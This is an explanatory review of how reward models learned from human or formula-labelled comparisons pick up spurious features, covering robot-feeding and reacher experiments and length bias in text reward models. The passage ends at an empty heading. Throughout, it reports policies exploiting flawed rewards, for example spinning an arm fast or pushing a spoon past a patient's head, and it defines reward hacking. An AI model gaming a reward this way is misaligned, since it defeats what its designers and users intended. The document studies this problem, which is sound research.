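# Spurious features in reward models learned from preferences, and what access to history adds

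## What does a reward model learn from comparisons, and when is a feature spurious?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an artificial agent. Developers use one when nobody can write the desired standard as a formula, such as what makes a conversation pleasant or a robot arm's movement careful. People compare pairs of behaviours and mark the better one, a learning algorithm fits the function to those marks, and further training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high score. A well-known weakness of this method is that the function can reproduce the marks by relying on spurious features, which accompany what people liked but are not part of why they liked it.

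Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the method to a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth when it should have used the distance. The two measures match until the spoon reaches the mouth, but past that point the signed difference keeps improving, so the model scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth.

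### From comparisons to a score

At each step, an agent receives a state, or a partial observation of one, and takes an action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a piece of a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy and a reward model while collecting human comparisons. The policy acted in a game or a physics simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the answers so far. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the reward model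 had to score the rest.

The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Let R(A) be the sum of the per-step rewards along trajectory A, and R(B) the same for B. Then

P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(B) shows that only the difference R(B) − R(A) matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward function's parameters to make the observed answers as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps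 every predicted probability at or below 95%.

Because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, they don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one can even add an arbitrary function of the prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term partial identifiability when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They explain that this is harmless whenever all the candidates lead to the same result in use. A constant shift is harmless because it changes the expected return of every policy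 by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

Spurious features come from a different gap, where candidate rewards agree on the pairs in the dataset but disagree about trajectories outside it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large box. A reward model that uses only colour makes no errors on these comparisons, but it may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and a thousand more with the same two boxes would not help distinguish size from colour, whereas a single pair with the colours swapped would.

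### The causal graph

Tien and colleagues draw the situation as a graph of causes, with four kinds of variable around the true reward, the standard by which the labels are given:

- x, the causal features, have an arrow into the true reward, which in turn has an arrow into the preference label.
- z, the nuisance features, have no arrow into the true reward. The reward model receives them as input all the same, and they may correlate with x, because the two share a cause or because of how someone collected the data.
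- u, the unobserved features, do affect the true reward, but the reward model never receives them.
- η, the noise and bias of the person who answers, acts on the label directly.

In Reacher, one of their test tasks, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends on the remaining distance and on the force the motors use, so the vector from fingertip to target and the motor torques belong to x, while the angles of the joints and the speed of their rotation belong to z. In the feeding task, the amount of food that has landed on the floor would be an example of u if the designers left it out of the model's input. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applies the graph to language models and treats the length of a response as the nuisance factor z.

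Whether a feature belongs to x or z depends on how the true reward responds to an intervention on that feature alone. If the true reward stays the same when only the colour of the box changes, colour is not causal, however well it predicts the labels. The answer also depends on the person and the task. For someone who wanted a red box for its colour, colour would be causal and size spurious, yet that person would have given the same answers to the original comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue that preference learning has to answer "what if" questions about responses altered in one respect, which a record of past choices can answer only under extra assumptions.

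The feeding robot doesn't fit the graph neatly, because the difference between spoon and mouth is a causal feature, and the true reward depends on its magnitude. The reward model had the right input but learned the wrong relation between it and the reward. Tien and colleagues allow for this. They say a model can do well on held-out data by using nuisance variables, or by using a faulty relation between causal variables and the reward that happens to hold in the training data. In the feeding case, the sign of the difference is spurious, and removing every nuisance input would leave it in place.

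### Two features, one set of labels

In the simplest case, a trajectory has two features with totals x and z, and its true return is x. The learned return is w_x·x + w_z·z, where training chooses the two weights. If x equals z in every training trajectory, the learned return on that data is (w_x + w_z)·x, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and every way of splitting that sum fits equally well. The table compares three ways to split a sum of 2.

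| Weights | Training trajectory, x = z = 3 | Honest trajectory, x = z = 5 | Trajectory with x = 0, z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_x = 2, w_z = 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| w_x = 1, w_z = 1 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| w_x = 0, w_z = 2 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| True return | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The three models match in the first two columns of numbers. They double the true return there, which makes the Bradley-Terry probabilities too confident but doesn't change the order of any two trajectories. Held-out comparisons from the same source won't distinguish the models either, because x equals z in those comparisons too, and all three models order every pair correctly. The models differ only in the last column. With both weights at 1, the honest trajectory has a learned return of 10 and a true return of 5, while the trajectory with no x has a learned return of 20 and a true return of 0. Given that gap of 10 in learned return,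 the Bradley-Terry formula predicts with near certainty that a person would choose the worthless trajectory.

Ordinary training would also tend to reach the equal split in this example. Because both features take the same values, gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally. A penalty on large squared weights, which Christiano and colleagues and Tien and colleagues both used in some form, is also smallest at the equal split. Neural networks are not linear in their inputs and may settle elsewhere, but the labels don't favor putting all the weight on x any more than they did with the linear model.

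The ambiguity can cause failure once a policy is optimized for the learned reward. The split between w_x and w_z would not matter if no trajectory could separate x from z. But an agent searching for high scores will raise w_x·x + w_z·z in whatever way is easiest, and if z is easier to raise than x, the agent will end up on trajectories where the two no longer agree.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. It makes two factors impossible to disentangle, whereas strong correlation only means that disentangling them is slow and takes a lot of data. They measured the effect of imperfect correlation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined a true reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, computed the labels from it, and built training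 sets in which the two ratings correlated to different degrees. On new examples with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On examples where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% over the same range. At a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found in the dataset as a whole, accuracy was 67.8% on examples with the same correlation and 59.7% on those with a negative one.

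These results have two limitations. Both ratings counted towards the true reward, so the experiment concerns misplaced weight among causal features, not reliance on a feature that has no effect on the reward. Also, nearly five points of the gap were present even without any correlation in training. Still, the gap more than doubled as the correlation rose, and accuracy on familiar examples barely reflected this increase.

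### Causal confusion and its relatives

Several overlapping terms describe this kind of failure. Causal confusion is a model's reliance on spurious features instead of causal ones. The term applies to both reward models and policies that imitate an expert. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for causal confusion during reward learning.

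Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification as a case where the learned reward has low test error but a policy that optimizes it does badly under the true reward. Because the test error is low, one has to train a policy to establish misidentification. In the two-feature example, weights of 1 and 1 are already causal confusion, but they become misidentification only once a policy finds the trajectory with x = 0 and z = 20.

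Reward hacking is a behavior of the policy, which gets a high score from a flawed reward without doing the intended task. The flaw may be in either a formula that an engineer wrote by hand or a learned function.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent correctly rewarded for getting the coin can still learn to run right rather than to seek the coin. The error is in the policy, so correcting the reward model would not fix it.

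### Rewards that depend on the past

All the rewards above look at one step at a time. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called Markovian, and most work on reward models assumes one. But a person who watches a clip remembers its beginning when judging its end. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the general case with a memory state h, which starts at a fixed value and changes at every step:

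h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t), with reward R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).

The function δ computes the new memory from the old memory, the current state s_t and the action a_t. The reward for the step also depends on the new memory, which makes it history-dependent. The sum of these rewards over the steps can go into the Bradley-Terry formula like any other return, although Early and colleagues trained on numerical returns from a programmed judge, not on comparisons.

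In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns reward for time spent in a treasure zone, but only if it has first fetched a key from another zone. The state contains only the agent's position. The memory h starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. The reward at each step is h inside the treasure zone and 0 outside it. If two agents each spend ten steps at the same spot in the treasure zone, and only one has fetched the key, that agent earns 10 and the other earns 0. A Markovian reward model has to give both the same score for those steps. In the causal graph, whether the agent has fetched the key is an unobserved feature u.

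Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the designers put into the state. The same reward becomes Markovian if the state includes the key flag as well as the agent's position. Many systems give the reward model a little of the past. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four observations, and the feeding robot's reward model received the spoon's previous position. The memory h can also represent something outside the environment, such as the mood of the person judging or their habit of weighting the end of an experience more than its middle, and the equations stay the same. They do require that h not affect what happens next in the environment, though it may affect the reward.

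A history feature is an input computed from the past, such as an event flag or a count of elapsed steps, and it can be causal or spurious like any other feature. Early and colleagues also built a timer task, in which the step count is causal because the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. In the key task, the true reward does not depend on the step count, but the detour to the key takes time, so rewarded visits tend to come late in the trajectory. In comparisons from such data, a late arrival at the treasure could predict the label nearly as well as the key does.

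## What happened when robot reward models were tested for causal confusion?

The two-feature example is only arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training on a realistic task produces the same failure. The most thorough experiments on this used simulated robots. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues described their work as the first systematic study of the problem for rewards learned from preferences. They published an extended version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, which is the source of the feeding robot and causal graph above.

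### How the experiments worked

Each task came with a reward formula that the simulator's developers had written by hand. Tien and colleagues treated this formula as the true reward. They used it to label the comparisons and later to grade the finished policies, but the reward model had to work from the labels alone. There were four main tasks:

- Reacher is the task described above, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.
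- In Feeding, the true reward combines the distance from spoon to mouth, the size of the robot's movements, the amount of food that reaches the mouth or the floor, and terms for the patient's comfort, such as the force of the robot against the body.
- In Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm repeatedly without pressing too hard.
- In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to reach its landing point slowly and upright, with little use of its engines.

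The procedure was the same for each task:

1. Reinforcement learning on the true reward produced an expert policy.
2. To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The probability of a random action ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points.
3. They compared every trajectory with every other. Forty trajectories gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140 and 324 gave 52,326. The trajectory with the higher true return always won, so these labels contained no mistakes.
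4. They fitted a reward model, a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and measured its accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories.
5. They trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and a reference policy on the true reward for equally long. The results are averages over three random seeds.

These conditions were more favorable to reward learning than those usually found in practice. The labels were perfect and plentiful, and in the three robot tasks the model's input included every feature the true reward used.

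### Accurate models, poor policies

With the largest dataset, the reward models ordered 93% to 98% of the test pairs correctly, but the policies trained on these reward models did far worse than the reference policies.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

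The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, which has no success rate. The learned reward had a test accuracy of 94.3%, but the policy trained on it earned a true return of −747, compared with 179 for the reference policy.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. It barely helped in Itch Scratching, where success rose from 0% to 1.3%. In Reacher, moving from the medium to the large dataset raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% and success from 5.3% to 10.0%, but the true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7. Choosing between those two models by test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one whose policy had the lower true return.

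A policy can be bad because the reward is bad or because reinforcement learning failed. To separate the two explanations, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with both rewards. The next table gives these scores for the largest dataset and adds HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run forwards. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so only scores under the same reward and in the same row are comparable.

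| Task | Learned return, new policy | Learned return, reference policy | True return, new policy | True return, reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | −1.4 | −6.3 | −747.1 | 178.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 190.6 | 816.0 | 1,236.7 | 3,446.6 |

In the first four tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good reference policy. The mistake was therefore in the reward, and better optimization would not have favoured the reference policy. If reinforcement learning had merely failed to find behaviour with a high learned reward, the reference policy would have had the higher score, and better training might have closed the gap.

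In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the learned reward correctly gave the reference policy a much higher score than the new policy, which had a success rate of 33.0% against the reference policy's 86.0%. Tien and colleagues attributed the new policy's poor performance to reinforcement learning and expected more careful tuning to fix it, although they did not show this. The learned reward was misidentified only with the smallest dataset, where it gave the new policy 1,608 and the reference policy 1,101. With 7,140 comparisons, it scored the two about equally, and the new policy succeeded 64.7% of the time. Their explanation is that HalfCheetah's true reward is easy to learn because it depends almost entirely, and in a simple way, on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

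### Which features the models relied on

To find out where the wrong scores came from, Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency. They ran a trajectory from the new policy through the reward model, held the model's weights fixed, and computed how much a small change in each input would change the reward at each step. A positive gradient means raising the input raises the reward. They considered these gradients alongside how widely each input varied, because an input with a small gradient can still have a large effect on the reward if its range is large. For example, an input with a gradient of 0.05 and a range of 100 can add about 5 to the reward, compared with only 0.2 for an input with a gradient of 1 and a range of 0.2.

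In Reacher, the learned reward had a slight positive gradient for the angular velocity of the joints, which is not part of the true reward. Those velocities varied enormously in the policy's trajectories. The policy had learned to spin the arm very fast, because the many small rewards for speed added up to more than the reward for reaching toward the target.

In Feeding, the gradient for the signed difference between spoon and mouth was positive almost everywhere, the error described earlier, so the robot pushed the spoon into and past the patient's head. The 2022 version reports other failures in the same task. Successful feeding involves light contact with the mouth, and some robots learned to seek contact with any part of the patient, including the torso. One spilled the food in front of the patient.

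The Itch Scratching robot hovered its tool around without scratching the itch. Its reward model had strong positive gradients for two components of the vector between tool and target, and for the last two of the arm's seven joint angles, which don't affect the true reward.

How the trajectories were made may explain why such features predicted the labels so well. Within each task, the trajectories differed mainly in how many of the expert's actions were replaced with random ones. Any feature that changes with the amount of randomness will therefore help predict which trajectory is better, in both the training and test sets. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward is not a mixture of expert and random actions.

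### Extra inputs, missing inputs and hard combinations

Many of the reward models' inputs were nuisance features, which Tien and colleagues also call distractors. They list 8 of the 13 numbers describing each step in Reacher as distractors, and 21 of the 40 in Feeding.

The 2022 version tested the effect of spurious features by starting with almost none and then adding more. The researchers designed a handful of features that corresponded directly to the true reward and fitted a linear reward model to 2,000 comparisons. The resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of Feeding trials and 90.7% of Itch Scratching trials. They did less well on Reacher, probably because the chosen features left out the size of the actions, which the true reward penalizes. When the researchers added the raw measurements, such as joint angles and head position, the learned rewards got worse. The larger input still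 contained all the original features, so the model had lost no information, but it had more ways to explain the same labels.

In the ICLR version, removing the distractors generally improved the policies, except in Feeding, where the main error was the wrong sign on a causal feature.

Leaving out inputs can do more damage than adding them. The true reward in Feeding depends on where the food goes, and in one experiment Tien and colleagues hid this information from the reward model. The success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% for a model that received it. (These two rates are best compared only with each other, because the model with full information did much better here than the one in the first table.) The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but let the food fall off on the way. Saliency analysis showed that the model had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth, a causal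 feature it could still observe, and had also put weight on one joint angle and two components of the action, which were spurious. The policy didn't need to observe the food, since reinforcement learning with the true reward produced proper feeding from the same limited observations.

In Itch Scratching, the model failed to learn what counts as a scratch, even though its input included the tool's previous position and force, the history needed to recognize one. Under the true reward, the tool must be within a certain distance of the itch, must have moved at least a minimum distance since the last contact, and must keep its force below a limit. The model still failed to learn this rule after the researchers gave it more data and a larger network, removed the distractors, and made sure that the labels were perfect and every relevant feature was visible. Performance rose sharply once they added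 an input called "scratched", which directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred.

Tien and colleagues suspect that simple correlations, each involving a few variables, kept the model from learning the rule that combines many. The saliency maps are consistent with this. Each input's gradient stayed roughly constant throughout the trajectory, whereas under the real rule the effect of moving the tool depends on where it is and how hard it is pressing. But the maps can't show that the correlations caused the failure, because the rule may just have been hard to learn from whole-trajectory comparisons.

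### Closer on the training data, further away on the policy's data

Saliency examines one input at a time. To compare whole reward functions, the researchers used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. EPIC first removes certain differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the remaining values over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

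distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. Because the distance depends on which steps are used to compute it, Tien and colleagues measured the distance from learned to true reward twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on the steps that the new policy visited.

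One experiment compared the standard reward model with a larger network that had three hidden layers of 256 units. The larger network looked slightly better on the training data, where its distance from the true reward was 0.210, against 0.233 for the standard model. On the policy's data it was worse, at 0.707 against 0.598. Converted to correlations with the true reward, these distances show a fall from about 0.91 to about zero for the larger network, and from about 0.89 to 0.28 for the standard model.

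The effect of network size on policy performance varied with the task and the amount of data. In Feeding, with the largest dataset, performance rose steadily with network size. In Reacher it rose at first and then fell below the level of the smallest network, and with small datasets larger networks did worse. The 2022 version named model capacity and spurious features as main sources of causal confusion, but the ICLR version concludes only that more capacity doesn't necessarily help. It also reports that validation accuracy tended to agree with policy performance in these experiments, so validation accuracy can be informative.

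Errors in the labels had a similar effect. Tien and colleagues simulated a person whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the worse trajectory sometimes wins, mostly when the two are close in quality. Fewer than 3% of the comparisons were mislabelled, but the resulting policies were worse than those from perfect labels, and worse still when the input also contained distractors. Adding more of the noisy data lowered performance further. Reward models that were 99.5% accurate led to worse policies than 98.5% accurate models trained on less data. The share of wrong labels stayed between 2.7% and 2.9% across dataset sizes, so changes in that share are unlikely to explain much of the decline.

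The ranking of these models by EPIC distance also reversed between the training data and the policy's data. In Feeding, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the policy's data (0.164 against 0.130). This reversal is much weaker evidence than the one for network size, because all four distances correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 and the averages cover only three seeds.

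A third measure is how far the policy's behaviour departs from the training data. If optimizing a wrong reward leads a policy into unfamiliar situations, a network should easily distinguish the steps it visits from those in the training data. Tien and colleagues trained such a network, called a discriminator. For each step, an ideal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the step's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the training data. Its average output over the policy's steps minus its average over the training steps is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

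The estimated distribution shift was 4.7 for the Feeding model that could observe the food and 45.7 for the one that could not. Noisy labels raised the first figure to 13.2. In Itch Scratching, the estimate was 8.6 with the "scratched" input and 15.6 without it. These results support the view that a misidentified reward leads to a larger distribution shift, but other results don't fit as well. Removing distractors lowered the estimate from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. In Reacher, noisy labels raised it with the medium dataset and lowered it slightly with the large one. Small differences probably mean little, because each estimate uses only 50 trajectories from each distribution and depends on how well the discriminator has learned.

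None of these measures could simply have replaced test accuracy. EPIC did give an early warning about the hidden food, with a distance of 0.684 on the training data against 0.165 for the model with full information. But EPIC requires the true reward, which nobody has when preference learning is useful. The KL estimate requires a trained policy. Saliency needs neither a true reward nor a new kind of training, but someone has to inspect the gradients and know which ones are wrong.

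### Two attempts at a cure

Because the failures accompanied distribution shift, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the shift by subtracting the discriminator's KL estimate from the learned reward. They tested four weights for this penalty, from 0.01 to 10, and performance got worse. The discriminator was also learned, and the policy apparently found ways to get a good score from it too. The researchers had trained the discriminator beforehand and did not update it as the policy changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about a penalty that keeps up with the policy.

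The researchers also tried collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In principle this directly addresses the problem, because once the policy starts to spin the arm, the spinning trajectories enter the dataset and lose their comparisons. They began with a reward model and policy trained in the usual way. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with one another and with all the original trajectories, added the results to the dataset, and trained both a little further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low, but the policy was still poor.

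This result is evidence against the idea that any amount of fresh data will fix the reward, but it covers only one schedule. Each round adjusted a reward model that already contained the mistake, and allowed only ten passes over the data and 100 policy updates. Tien and colleagues leave open the possibility that active and iterative data collection could ease the problem. They consider unobserved causal features a harder case, because new comparisons cannot supply an input that the model lacks.

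### How far the results carry

The labels came from a formula, so these experiments provide little evidence about the habits of real people, such as inattention or changing standards. The networks were small, with a few dozen numbers as input, and three seeds are few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary a lot between runs. The choice of tasks also matters, since Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching all require an arm to bring its tip to a target. Tien and colleagues found their tasks surprisingly difficult, given that earlier work had learned good rewards for Atari games and simulated running from rankings of at most 24 trajectories, or 276 comparisons.

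The way of generating trajectories appears to matter less. For Reacher, the researchers' mixture of expert and random actions did at least as well as an established method that takes trajectories from different stages of a policy's training. In the 2022 version, they also used human demonstrations meant to be instructive. The reward models then needed less data, but causal confusion remained.

### Later tests on robots and in games

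Studies since 2024 have found related failures with other tasks, inputs and labels, though none of those discussed here reran the original experiments. The closest in design is *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, which used small grid worlds with built-in spurious cues. In three of its six tasks, the agent has to walk to a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stays in place. Because the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but the water would settle wherever an agent stopped.

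The training and test environments in these three tasks were identical, so any failure had to come from optimizing the learned reward. In the simplest task, standard preference learning reached an average return of 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2) over five seeds, while a method that chose its comparisons more carefully reached 18.1 (standard deviation 2.2). In a version with a strip of lava to cross, standard learning averaged 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8). The researchers attribute the wide spread to the number of seeds in which the reward model settled on the spurious goal. The same data could thus lead to a good or bad reward depending on the random start, as one would expect if the labels fit two explanations.

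Two studies tested reward models that use camera images. Hwang and colleagues tested their example of the red and blue boxes on a simulated robot arm, with the colours swapped after training. A standard reward model trained on the comparisons alone tended to rely on colour, and adding people's stated reasons made it up to 1.5 times as accurate under such shifts. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), a visual reward model trained on 150 comparisons responded to parts of the image unrelated to the task. Doubling the number of comparisons improved the robot's policy slightly. Attention to the wrong part of an image suggests a spurious cue but doesn't prove that the cue changed the scores.

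In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) checked whether three current general-purpose reward models ranked videos of real robots in the same order as human evaluators, who had already graded them. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs of videos. On tasks that required using a tool, they agreed on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The models often rewarded visible progress and missed what had gone wrong. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and the rewards kept rising as the lid knocked into the bowl.

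This evidence is only partly comparable with the results of Tien and colleagues. The three models had learned mainly from successful demonstrations, artificial failures or general image-and-text training, not from human comparisons of robot behaviour. Their errors also showed up in the ranking test, whereas the models of Tien and colleagues passed such a test and failed later. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of recorded failures in robot datasets. They found that showing one of the models real videos of failures brought its rankings closer to human ones.

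Researchers still dispute whether better test scores lead to better policies. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress through a task and used these estimates as extra reward. When comparisons between whole trajectories were added to the training, part of the model learned to order 95.0% of held-out pairs correctly. The policies did not benefit, averaging 19.4% success over the course of training, compared with 19.6% without the comparisons. The likely reason, which is different from causal confusion, is that the reward came from the progress estimates, and a judgment about a whole trajectory gives little information about when progress was made or lost.

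*Robometer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its reward model also learned from both progress labels and comparisons, and the versions that did better in reward tests led to faster policy learning. The researchers checked this on two simulated tasks that reinforcement learning could eventually solve from a success signal alone. They could measure how quickly a policy learned, but such tasks are less likely to reveal a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour.

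The clearest contrary case comes from walking robots. *MAPL* (2026) trained each reward model on only 500 pairs of trajectories and used it to teach a simulated robot to move at a commanded speed. Over five seeds, the policies matched those trained on a reward that experts had carefully tuned, and did better on some terrains. The task alone did not guarantee success, since another preference-based method in the same comparison produced useful policies only when it also used the tuned reward. Still, the result resembles HalfCheetah, where the true reward depended mostly on speed and more data was enough to correct the learned reward.

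## Do reward models for text rely on spurious features too?

A reward model for text is usually a large language model adapted to output a single score for a prompt and a response. Many of its labels come from people, whereas the labels in the robot experiments came from a formula. These models also rely on spurious features, and response length is a well-documented example.

### Longer answers and higher scores

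Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fitted reward models to three collections of comparisons, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The WebGPT labels came from people who compared answers to general questions, and the Stack labels came from upvotes on technical forums. For RLCD, a language model wrote one response to a normal instruction and another to an instruction that asked for a worse one. In all three, the preferred response was somewhat more often the longer one, so always picking the longer response would be right more often than guessing.

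The table shows the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt. The last two columns are for models trained on balanced data, which the researchers made by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
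|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently each model ordered each training pair. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident and right, the longer response was usually the preferred one, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have shaped the model more than the rest of the data.

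On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance. On Stack, the model's accuracy stayed well above chance without favouring length, so the model had learned something else about good answers. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so equal numbers of long and short winners were not enough to remove the bias. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

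The researchers then trained a policy on a reward that measured only how close the response came to a target length. On WebGPT, its answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models instead of people, and they may have favoured long answers too. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, so length bias in the judges can't fully explain the result.

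*RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The correlations in the table don't prove that the models used this shortcut, because longer answers may also be more complete, and the reward model may be responding to that. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format cues by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, but a correlation between one of these counts and the score likewise doesn't prove that the feature raised the score.

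### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change the feature, leave the rest of the response alone, and compare the scores. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call the average difference a treatment effect, as in a medical trial. They used the language model GPT-4o to write the altered versions and told it, for example, to make an answer longer and change nothing else.

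The rewriter doesn't follow the second half of that instruction perfectly. In one test, the researchers checked whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward score, which it presumably shouldn't. They added misspellings to the reviews that started with a vowel. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

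RATE avoids this mistake by rewriting the response twice. GPT-4o changed the first word back to "It", and the review, now with correct spelling, still scored −5.6. The two rewritten versions differ in their first letter but not in their spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is zero.

In symbols, let the score be f(w) + g(s), where w is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and s stands for everything the rewriter may change by accident. For a response that starts with the feature, the two comparisons are:

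- Original minus first rewrite: f(1) + g(original) − f(0) − g(rewritten)
- Second rewrite minus first rewrite: f(1) + g(rewritten) − f(0) − g(rewritten) = f(1) − f(0)

The cancellation requires that the accidental changes be the same on average whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score not depend on the feature. When the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

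Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than they did by comparing the average scores of long and short responses. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison. One of the models was designed to correct several suspected biases of another, including length. The RATE results suggest that the correction reduced length bias less than it had seemed to, and that it may also have penalized complexity.

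The method still depends on how well a rewriter can change one feature without changing others. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to sound negative, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Length is especially hard to isolate, because extra words either add information or pad the text. If lengthening a response tends to add technical terms and shortening it tends to remove them, the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, and rewriting twice doesn't cancel them.

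### Comparing reward models with people

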